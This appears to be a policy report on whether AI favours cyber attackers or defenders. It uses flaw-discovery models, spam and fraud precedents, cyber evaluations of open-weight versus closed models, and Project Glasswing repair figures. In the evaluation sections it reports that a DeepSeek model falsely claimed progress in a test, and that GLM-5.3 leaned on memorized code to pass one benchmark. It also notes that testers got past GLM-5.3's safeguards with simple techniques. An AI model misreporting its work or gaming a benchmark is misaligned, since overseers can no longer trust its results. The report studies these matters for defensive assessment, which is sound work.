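Suppose that in the ten-flaw program, a flaw's difficulty alone determines which models find it, so a better model always finds everything a worse one does. A defender who finds and fixes 60% of the flaws is then safe from an attacker who can find only 50%, even though four flaws remain. If discoveries were independent, the same attacker would break in 89% of the time.

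Cases between the two extremes are more plausible. Suppose the defender fixes 90% of all flaws but 98% of those the attacker can find, because the two models notice similar things. An attacker who finds half the flaws then has a 10% chance of breaking in, rather than 40%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws. They suggested that highly optimized tools might find more of the same flaws than people searching in their own ways. Earlier evidence suggested that human researchers seldom did. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker was unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, so finding and fixing flaws hardly reduced the attacker's supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the most sophisticated later analysis supported him but was not conclusive. Those studies predate today's AI models, so they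 don't establish how often two such models find the same flaws.

Overlap between models protects the program only while the defender stays ahead. A defender who stops after repairing 60% of the flaws is safe only until attackers get a model that finds 70%. About one flaw in ten is then both unrepaired and findable by the attacker, who gets in 65% of the time. To stay safe, the defender has to use each new model to repair more flaws before attackers get a comparable one.

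Finding the same flaws as the attacker also doesn't help the defender when the fixes aren't installed. If the defender's model finds every flaw that the attacker's does, but 40% of the fixes aren't in place, an attacker who finds half the flaws still gets in 89% of the time.

Models that find the same flaws would create a further risk if they also wrote the same code. Lohn warns that a few AI systems could write much of the world's software, or defend many organizations with the same settings, so a weakness in one place would appear in all of them. He thinks developers could reduce the danger by instructing the AI to vary its work.

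### What reviewers conclude about computer security

Three reviews from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether AI favors attackers or defenders, partly because they were answering different questions.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that AI, including decades of machine learning in security software, has so far helped defenders on balance. By 2018, up to 94% of the malicious programs that defenders discovered could change their own code, which made them hard to catch by comparing files with a list of known threats. Defenders used machine learning to look for suspicious patterns instead. These tools are cheap to run, so a company can use them everywhere.

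He thinks this could change for three reasons. One is the cost of running the most capable models. Suppose, for illustration, that examining a program thoroughly costs $1,000. A company with 5,000 programs would have to spend $5 million, while an attacker could examine ten of them for $10,000. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument about computing power, because a defender may need several hundred times as much computing as an attacker just to examine every program the attacker might target.

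Withers's other reasons are automation and attackers' tolerance for errors. Sophisticated attacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which may help explain why cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI that automated whole attacks would remove that delay. AI also makes mistakes, and attackers who don't mind collateral damage can tolerate more of them than a hospital can. When Withers wrote, models had only a limited ability to run complex attacks alone. GPT-6 Astra's strong results in Irregular's simulated attacks have since made his warning about automation more urgent.

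*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) covers only recent systems such as large language models and the agents built on them. The researchers searched papers and reports of real incidents, and rated each step of attack and defense on a four-level scale from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. Most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research, but criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people with fake messages, voices and videos. Defenders were using AI to test software and detect intrusions, but hardly at all to judge which flaws mattered or to repair them. The researchers found no work specifically on using AI to help get fixes installed.

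They conclude that recent AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, and that a coordinated effort could later tip the balance toward defenders. Most incident reports describe the final damage but not what AI contributed at each step, so criminals may have been using AI more than the ratings suggest. The evidence about repair is more useful for judging a leader's advantage, because it shows that defenders use AI least when fixing the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

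The two reviews' conclusions are closer than they look. Withers includes cheap pattern-recognition tools that defenders have used for many years, most of which Guo and colleagues leave out. Both expect that newer systems could favor attackers and think that developers and governments can change the result.

Lohn does not give one answer for the whole field. He asks how AI will shift the current balance between attackers and defenders, which avoids the older dispute about which side has the advantage. He considers several levels of AI ability and several degrees of control over who gets it, and lists 44 possible effects, some favoring attackers and others defenders. He thinks AI may help defenders more by testing fixes than by writing them faster, because organizations have historically taken much longer to install a fix than its developers took to produce it.

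Corsi and colleagues explain why a single answer for all of AI would be even less useful, since the same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. They identify six factors that affect the balance: what the system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how its developers release it and how it spreads, its safeguards, and the society it enters. An open-weight model scores badly for safety on modification and safeguards, even if it's weaker than the best hosted model. But its openness also lets a small security company adapt it for defense. The list doesn't include weights for the factors, so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a particular release was dangerous.

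According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tools that help defenders find vulnerabilities may also help attackers, and policymakers still have to judge whether a given defensive project improves security overall.

These judgments about the balance all assume that defenders make some effort, but many organizations make very little. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's model to organizations that lag in security and points out that attackers win easily against a company that invests nothing in defense. In the ten-flaw program, if the defender fixes nothing, an attacker with only a 10% chance of finding each flaw gets in 65% of the time.

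## What do spam, antivirus and payment fraud show?

Spam, viruses and payment fraud are the usual examples of contests in which large defenders outspend attackers and protect everybody else. A person who invests nothing in stopping spam usually sees little of it because their email provider filters it, whereas an organization that invests nothing in security is easy to attack. All three problems are older than today's AI models, so researchers have had years to study what attackers earn, what the defense costs and what still gets through.

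### Spam

An email provider receives every message before its customer does. It can refuse mail from computers that have sent spam before, score the text of the rest, and move suspicious messages to a junk folder. A provider with millions of customers has an advantage because it sees the same campaign arrive in many accounts at once. Customers also correct its mistakes when they mark a message as junk or move one out of the junk folder.

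Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how little of a spam campaign gets through. They secretly joined Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals were using to send spam, and changed the links in some messages. Anyone who clicked one of these links reached a harmless copy of the advertised website, which recorded visits without collecting payment details.

Over 26 days, the researchers tracked 347.6 million messages advertising an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. In the researchers' test accounts, fewer than one message in 10,000 reached the inbox at Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail. The campaign produced 10,522 visits to the website and 28 attempted purchases, about one for every 12 million messages sent.

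The 28 orders would have been worth $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. Anecdotal reports put the price of hiring someone to send a million messages at just under $80. A spammer who kept half of each sale would have lost money unless sending had been about 20 times cheaper. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were running the campaign for themselves and paying for little more than two or three programmers. They estimated that the whole network could earn about $3.5 million a year this way, but warned against applying their numbers to other spam.

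An imperfect filter works well against a business like this. Blocking half the messages roughly halves the spammer's income, which may make the campaign unprofitable. By contrast, a defender who fixes half the flaws in the ten-flaw program still leaves five that an attacker can use.

The defense is expensive, though. Rao and Reiley's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 in costs for every dollar of revenue, and the ratio would be higher if it included costs outside America. Rao and Reiley add that the costs would have been much higher if firms hadn't invested in anti-spam technology. That investment was apparently worthwhile, but spam stayed under control only because people were willing to bear costs far larger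 than the spammers' gains.

Spammers also kept sending spam even though filters hid most of it from users. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) put spam at 80% to 90% of all email in the preceding years, with signs of a fall only in 2012. According to Kanich and colleagues, spammers adapted to each new defense. When providers refused mail from known spamming computers, spammers switched to networks of infected ones. They also began using software that made every message slightly different after filters learned to recognize repeated text.

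Another way to fight spam is to target the spammers' income. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and made over 100 purchases from the advertised shops. They wanted to know which companies supplied the web addresses, hosting, payment and delivery, and how easily a spammer could replace each one. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and infected computers to host a site cost between half a cent and 20 cents each. But a new bank account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange.

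Three banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by spam volume. The researchers kept ordering for another four months and found only one new bank. Closing a few bank accounts therefore seemed likely to do more damage than closing thousands of websites. This required card companies to put pressure on the banks rather than better software, and the researchers concluded that any such pressure was too weak at the time to stop the trade.

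### Antivirus

Antivirus programs originally relied on *signatures*, patterns that identify a known malicious file. The vendor has to obtain a copy of the file, write a signature and send it to customers. During the Storm study, several vendors wrote signatures for the researchers' harmless test program within days. Signatures would not have protected anyone who ran a real malicious program on its first day.

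Vendors later added tools that monitor programs for suspicious behavior, such as encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute. They also connected their products to central databases. When an unfamiliar file appears on one customer's computer, the vendor can check whether anyone else has it. If the file is malicious, the vendor can block it for everybody, so an attack on one customer helps protect the rest, as with spam.

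Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives test antivirus products against recent malicious files, and the best products block nearly all of them. The remaining harm depends on what the other files do. If a company receives 2,000 malicious files a year and its product blocks 99.5%, ten get through. They would be a nuisance if they only displayed advertisements, but a single ransomware file could leave the company with no working computers.

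Attackers can also buy the same products and alter a file until none of them detects it, and a gang that logs in with a stolen password may not need a malicious file. Antivirus has not contained ransomware. Visa (2026) recorded 19% more ransomware cases in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, and about four times as many as in 2021. Ten groups accounted for over 80% of the incidents. Visa counted only the cases its own team observed, so better monitoring may explain some of the increase. Ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, which lets them avoid the card networks and banks that the pill sellers depended on.

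### Payment fraud

When someone pays online by card, the shop's bank sends a request through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. Before that bank approves the payment, a model scores it for risk, using details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the cardholder's earlier purchases. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the cardholder usually notices and disputes it. The disputed payment can then serve as a training example for the next version of the model.

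Liability rules give companies a reason to pay for fraud detection. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, so most of the loss falls on banks and merchants. Merchants also lose money when a fraud model refuses genuine purchases. American Banker reports an analysis by the payment company Adyen in which half of merchants said they had experienced these false declines.

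Worldwide card fraud losses were $33.41 billion in 2024, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). That was 6.43 cents for every $100 of card purchases and cash withdrawals, down from 6.58 cents in 2023. Nilson Report projects that the rate will fall to about 5.7 cents in 2034, while total losses rise to $48.50 billion because people will use their cards more. The United States had 26% of the card volume and 42% of the losses, or about 10 cents per $100, twice the rate elsewhere. In Australia, the rate fell from 7.8 to 7.2 cents per $100 in a year, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. These rates leave out what companies spend on prevention, so they don't measure how much defenders pay for each dollar they save.

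Since 2020, European law has required *strong customer authentication*, which normally means that payers must confirm their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking regulator, reported jointly with the European Central Bank that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require this check. Sellers outside the area may differ in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the check helps.

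Fraudsters responded by persuading customers to send the money themselves. The bank then sees its real customer approving a transfer on their usual phone. European losses on credit transfers rose 16% to €2.2 billion in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of them. In Belgium in 2025, the average fraudulent card payment was €129 and the average fraudulent transfer was €2,392, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026).

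The same shift occurred in Britain in 2025. Payment Expert (2026) reports that losses from payments the customer hadn't authorized fell 5% to £703.4 million, while losses from scams in which the customer made the payment rose 19% to £576.4 million. Banks prevented a further £1.68 billion in losses, which the report equates to 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. That figure matches only if scam losses are left out. Including them lowers it to about 57p.

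Britain has tried to give banks the same incentive to stop scams that they have to stop stolen-card fraud. Under rules in force since October 2024, they must reimburse many scam victims. The regulator, the PSR, caps reimbursement at £85,000, and banks can deduct the first £100. Losses rose in 2025 anyway. Making banks pay gives them a reason to look for scams, but it doesn't make a scam easier to recognize when the customer wants to send the payment.

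### Generative AI on both sides

Visa found that in the first half of 2026, AI helped criminals carry out existing kinds of fraud faster and on a larger scale, but did not create new kinds. Criminals used it to write convincing messages in several languages, look for weak points and test payment controls. Defenders did well against one method, in which criminals guess card details by trying huge numbers of combinations, because Visa's network can see the attempts. The volume of guessing rose 35% in a year, while losses from cards exposed this way fell 21.4%. Visa blocked three times as many of these attempts as in the previous six months. Visa is reporting on its own service, but supporters of AI defense hope to see the same pattern of more attacks and less damage elsewhere.

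Defenders have done less well where AI helps criminals deceive people. PYMNTS's *Scams Get Personal*, published in September 2026, found that scams and stolen credentials accounted for more than half of the money lost to fraud, even though banks were spending more to stop them. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, describes criminals who trick a customer into revealing a one-time password, which is an extra security check. They then use it to add the customer's card to their own phone, so later payments from that phone look authentic.

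AI also makes it less expensive to repeat a fraud attempt. In a report described in Mint's *Global fraud losses hit $442 billion in 2025* (2026), Bureau, a company that sells fraud-prevention tools, says criminals can try the same fake identity at one bank after another for almost nothing. Its chief executive says that when one bank rejects an identity, the next bank may accept it within an hour, because neither sees the other's records. A card network sees payments from many banks, so it is better placed to notice such a pattern.

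The $442 billion is about 13 times the Nilson Report's figure for card fraud a year earlier. The two estimates use different methods, but they suggest that most fraud happens outside card payments, the channel with the strongest defenses.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. FICO reports that British losses from identity fraud fell 12% in 2025, even as AI made fake identities more convincing. Better detection could explain the drop, or criminals could have moved to easier kinds of fraud. Many of the companies publishing these figures also sell protection, which gives them a reason to describe both a growing threat and a successful defense.

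### When does outspending work?

The successes share four conditions. Each loss is small, defenders quickly learn which attempts were malicious, the attempts pass through a point that a defender controls, and somebody has a reason to pay for the defense.

These defenses reduce the average damage but don't stop every attack, so it matters that each loss is small. Suppose a defense stops 99.9% of attempts. If criminals attempt a million card frauds of €129 each, 1,000 succeed and the banks lose €129,000, which they can treat as a cost of doing business. If attackers make 1,000 attempts to shut off a city's water, the same defense leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

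| Threat | Small losses | Quick feedback | Chokepoint | Someone to bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Yes | Yes, users mark junk | Mail providers, and banks for the sales | Mail providers |
| Card fraud | Yes | Yes, customers dispute payments | Card networks and issuing banks | Banks and merchants |
| Transfer scams | Often not | Slower, since victims may not know | Banks, but the customer approves the payment | Banks in Britain, often the victim elsewhere |
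| Software attacks | Varies widely | Often slow | Partial | Patchy |
| Attacks on infrastructure | No | Rare events, so little to learn from | Few, since operators run separate systems | Operators or governments |
| Pathogens | No | Slow | Partial, through DNA orders | Mostly governments |

The defenders in the successful cases did not depend on having a much better model than the attackers. Nilson Report notes that criminals also adopt AI early. Banks and mail providers have an advantage because their position lets them see millions of attempts and refuse them. This supports Zuckerberg's argument about computing power more than the argument that leaders will always have better models. But extra computing power helps a bank because payments have to pass through its systems.

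An attack that sends the same malicious file to millions of people meets most of the conditions. Mail providers, browser makers and antivirus vendors can see it, learn from the first victims and protect the rest. An attack in which a gang spends weeks inside one hospital's network meets few of them. The loss may be enormous, the hospital may not notice until its files are locked, and its machines may not send data to anyone who could recognize the attack. An attacker who searches for flaws with a model on their own computer doesn't go through a provider that could detect or block the search.

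The developer of a widely used program is another kind of chokepoint, because one repair can protect every user who installs it. But not every program has someone to pay for repairs. A large software company has paying customers and a reputation to protect, while the PHP project has only a tiny staff.

Chokepoints can also become targets. Visa recorded 62% more incidents at outside companies that handle payments than in the previous six months. It linked such companies to about 56% of the stolen card credentials it identified. A criminal who breaks into one of them may get the card credentials of many banks' customers. An AI company that defended thousands of organizations through a single service would be a similarly attractive target.

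Spam, antivirus and payment fraud are poor precedents for protecting infrastructure. A power company can't absorb a regional blackout the way a bank absorbs the loss from a stolen card, and serious attacks are too rare to provide many examples for training a detector. A single release of a pathogen can spread to people far from where it began.

Governments can supply some of the missing conditions. They can decide who bears the loss, as Britain did for scams, and create chokepoints, for example by requiring DNA orders to be screened. They have less control over how much damage one successful attack does.

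## How long does the leaders' head start last?

Mail providers and card networks can protect people even if their models aren't much better than the criminals', because every message or payment passes through them. Attacks on software don't all pass through the people who repair it, and an attacker can use a flaw on any machine that lacks the fix. A stronger model therefore helps these defenders most if they finish the repairs before attackers get a model that can exploit the same flaws. In 2026, several groups tried to measure how long attackers take to get one.

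### What the tests found

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test that put GLM-5.2 four and seven months behind. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest call for ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 kept up with the February models, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5.

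In the other kind of test, models attacked simulated networks. In one, "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a company's network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It's also unclear from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

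In similar AISI tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, so the lead seems to have shrunk. AISI warns that this doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026 and made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined the results of several benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. In cyber security, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In overall ability, which includes mathematics and science, it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

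Epoch AI, a research organization, built a similar index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build an exploit. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. CAISI estimated a lag of around four months for the same model, according to The Straits Times.

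| Tester | Lagging model | Test | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | AISI's internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Combined cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About fifteen benchmarks, mostly exploits | 6 to 7 months |
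| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | CAISI's cyber evaluation | About 4 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the length of the tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of closed models on short, well-defined problems but completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It struggled to sustain long chains of dependent steps. Closed models began completing such scenarios in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that the first open-weight model to complete one was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Open-weight models therefore lagged by about seven months on this measure, as they did in AISI's simulated networks.

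The length of the lead also depends on whether one success is enough. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts. If one success is enough, the lead was little more than three months. But Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the best American models by the time Kimi K3 was tested.

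ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Models earn points for each stage they complete on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

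Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong study of general ability, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for cyber security, a measured lead of four months would mean a true lead of nearly eight. Two results hint that it might. CAISI relied on public benchmarks for GLM-5.2's cyber score, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test. In one Irregular test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that the researchers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code.

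Other biases can also affect the measured lead. The LessWrong study points out that the first model to pass a threshold is often a lucky one. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at an early lucky pass, which makes the lead look longer. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

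A lead measured in months also doesn't show how far apart the models are in ability. Four months before GLM-5.3's August launch was April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Six or seven months before was January or February, when no such model had been announced. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, so the two estimates could describe quite different abilities.

Defenders would also like to know how long a new closed model will stay ahead of open-weight models, which none of these tests can measure. The tests start with a new open-weight model and find the older closed model that it matches. A hospital that learned about Mythos Preview in April needed to know how many months would pass before an open-weight model matched it. *How far behind are open models?* calls the first the backward-looking gap and the second the forward-looking gap. The two are equal for any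 one pair of models, but the hospital could not measure the forward-looking gap until the open-weight model arrived.

For an outsider choosing a model today, the lead may be shorter than any of these figures. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but public users get them with the filters on, so a criminal who can't get past the filters doesn't have the system that CAISI tested. The open-weight models are also cheaper. At AISI's prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts wouldn't help if there were a step the model could never complete.

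### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it to selected defenders. Three weeks later, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws over the following months.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai said the model was so capable that it would withhold the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Until then, only selected security partners had access. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such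 a delay on safety grounds.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. But Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with GLM-5.3 once the parameters were public.

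*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, under a license that lets anyone use and modify the model. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had a head start of a little under five months, and Z.ai's partners had two weeks.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives a model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and the model has to build an attack. GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, which Anthropic wrote, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had succeeded at none of these tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Gaps this small between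 GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be chance, since the second test used only 100 tasks.

A 12% success rate can still matter because an attacker can try again. In separate ExploitBench results that Anthropic described, Mythos Preview eventually built full exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws. Attempts are also cheap. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, at a cost of $20.40. With researchers guiding it, the full model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious page.

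Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts its own strongest cyber models, so it benefits if people see an open-weight rival as dangerous. It has less to gain from saying that the rival equaled a model it had been too worried to release. The finding also fits a test by Japan's AI Safety Institute, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques.

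In August, defenders lost their head start on the abilities of April's model, but Z.ai had not caught up with the frontier. CAISI's four-month estimate still put American systems clearly ahead. Axios reported that, in Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits. According to Realtid, Google's Gemini 4 Argon later completed all 12 of the attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 in a similar test.

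### Finding a flaw and using it

The lead also varies between the stages of an attack. In July 2026 Hacktron, a security company, ran its own testing tool with each of eight models and counted the real flaws each found in the same open-source application. Open-weight models found only slightly fewer than the best frontier models.

They did worse when they had to turn flaws into a complete attack. In another Hacktron test that month, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.5 got as far as running their own code on the target. GLM-5.2 and an earlier Kimi model broke out of a restricted environment but got no further, and the tester guessed they were about four months behind. DeepSeek's model repeatedly reported progress it hadn't made.

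The gap was wider in October, after the PHP flaws became public. To exploit them, an attacker has to corrupt a server's memory without seeing the result. The layout of that memory depends on how someone built PHP, which extensions they added and which application runs on top, so an exploit for one server rarely works on another. Hacktron gave models an existing exploit and measured how long they took to adapt it to a new target. Frontier models needed hours, and the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

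This pattern is fairly good news for defenders. A small company without trusted access could use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own software, while an attacker with the same model would still struggle to turn those flaws into working exploits. But the advantage disappears if one person with a frontier system adapts an exploit to many targets and shares the results, because running a finished exploit takes no AI.

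### Is the lead long enough to make repairs?

For a repair to arrive in time, the defenders must finish three jobs before the lead runs out:

time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time to install it < lead

Installing a fix often takes longer than finding the flaw or writing the fix. Suppose half of the machines still lacking a fix receive it every three months. If the fix is ready on the first day of a five-month lead, 2^(−5/3), or 31%, of the machines are still exposed at the end. If finding the flaw and writing the fix take the first two months, only three months are left for installing it, and 50% are still exposed.

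More realistically, a defender finds flaws throughout the lead, so the later fixes have hardly any time to spread. The last column of this table gives the average share of machines still exposed to each flaw when the lead ends, if fixes come out at a steady rate.

| Lead | Every fix ready on the first day | Fixes released steadily during the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 65% |
| 5 months | 31% | 59% |
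| 7 months | 20% | 50% |
| 10 months | 10% | 39% |

On these assumptions, the difference between AISI's four-month and seven-month estimates matters, but neither lead is long enough. Cutting exposure to 1% would take a lead of 20 months, even if every fix were ready at the start. Installing fixes faster would help as much as a longer lead. If half the remaining machines were patched every six weeks instead of every three months, a five-month lead would leave 10% exposed, the same as a ten-month lead at the slower rate.

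Real organizations don't patch at a constant rate. After the PHP fixes came out, the number of vulnerable machines on the open internet fell by about 67% in a week, according to measurements by the security company Wiz that Hacktron cites. At that pace, about 1% would have been left after a month. But nearly half of the affected organizations still had a vulnerable machine at the end of the week, and an intruder may need only one. A cloud company can repair thousands of machines at once, whereas a clinic may not know that its firewall runs PHP.

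A published fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives models the patch, so the near tie between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview applies directly to attacks on machines whose owners haven't installed a fix. If a defender finds a flaw in the last weeks of the lead, publishing the fix helps attackers target machines that haven't installed it, but waiting leaves every machine open to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

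A Lawfare commentary argues that governments should stop counting on the lead and prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Its author calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle and would put less effort into export bans and mandatory guardrails and more into securing government and private systems. Much of that work, such as turning on automatic updates or replacing software that no longer gets fixes, can begin before any developer has a lead because it doesn't depend on finding new flaws.

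## How much was repaired during the 2026 head start?

Project Glasswing is the best public evidence of what defenders can repair during a lead. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview and also used the model to search open-source software for flaws. By early September, shortly after GLM-5.3 became public, Anthropic had counted 26,153 possible flaws in open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had patched 421 of these flaws. Companies that searched their own code seem to have repaired many more, but nobody has published a total.

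### From a possible flaw to a fix

The first partners, about 50, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic announced on June 2 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations would join if they met its security requirements. Partners mostly scanned software they build or run themselves.

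Anthropic, meanwhile, scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone may use and change open-source code, and much of the internet depends on it, but volunteers maintain most of it. When Mozilla finds a flaw in its Firefox browser, its own engineers can write the fix and put it in the next release. A flaw that Anthropic finds in someone else's project has to pass through more hands, in a process that Anthropic (2026) describes on a public dashboard:

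1. The model produces a *candidate*, which is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
3. The firm or Anthropic sends the report privately to the project's maintainers.
4. The maintainers decide whether they agree, then write, test and release a fix.
5. Companies that package the software pass the fix on, and users install it.

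Some maintainers ask to skip the second step and receive everything at once, which gets them reports sooner but means they have to weed out the false ones themselves. The public normally learns the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update.

### What companies fixed in their own code

In a progress update on May 22, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the usual scale. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in the top two grades.

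Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and Microsoft expected its monthly batches of patches to keep growing. Only Mozilla's example includes the number of flaws fixed. Anthropic chose which examples to publish, so they probably lean toward the successes.

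Anthropic's business customers also made many repairs with a weaker model, Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. In three weeks, they used it in Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since a company may count fixes for trivial flaws. But Anthropic says much of the difference arose because the companies were fixing their own code, while the open-source fixes usually depended on volunteers. The 20-fold gap in favor of the weaker model suggests that control over the code mattered more for repairs than the quality of the AI.

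### The open-source count

By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

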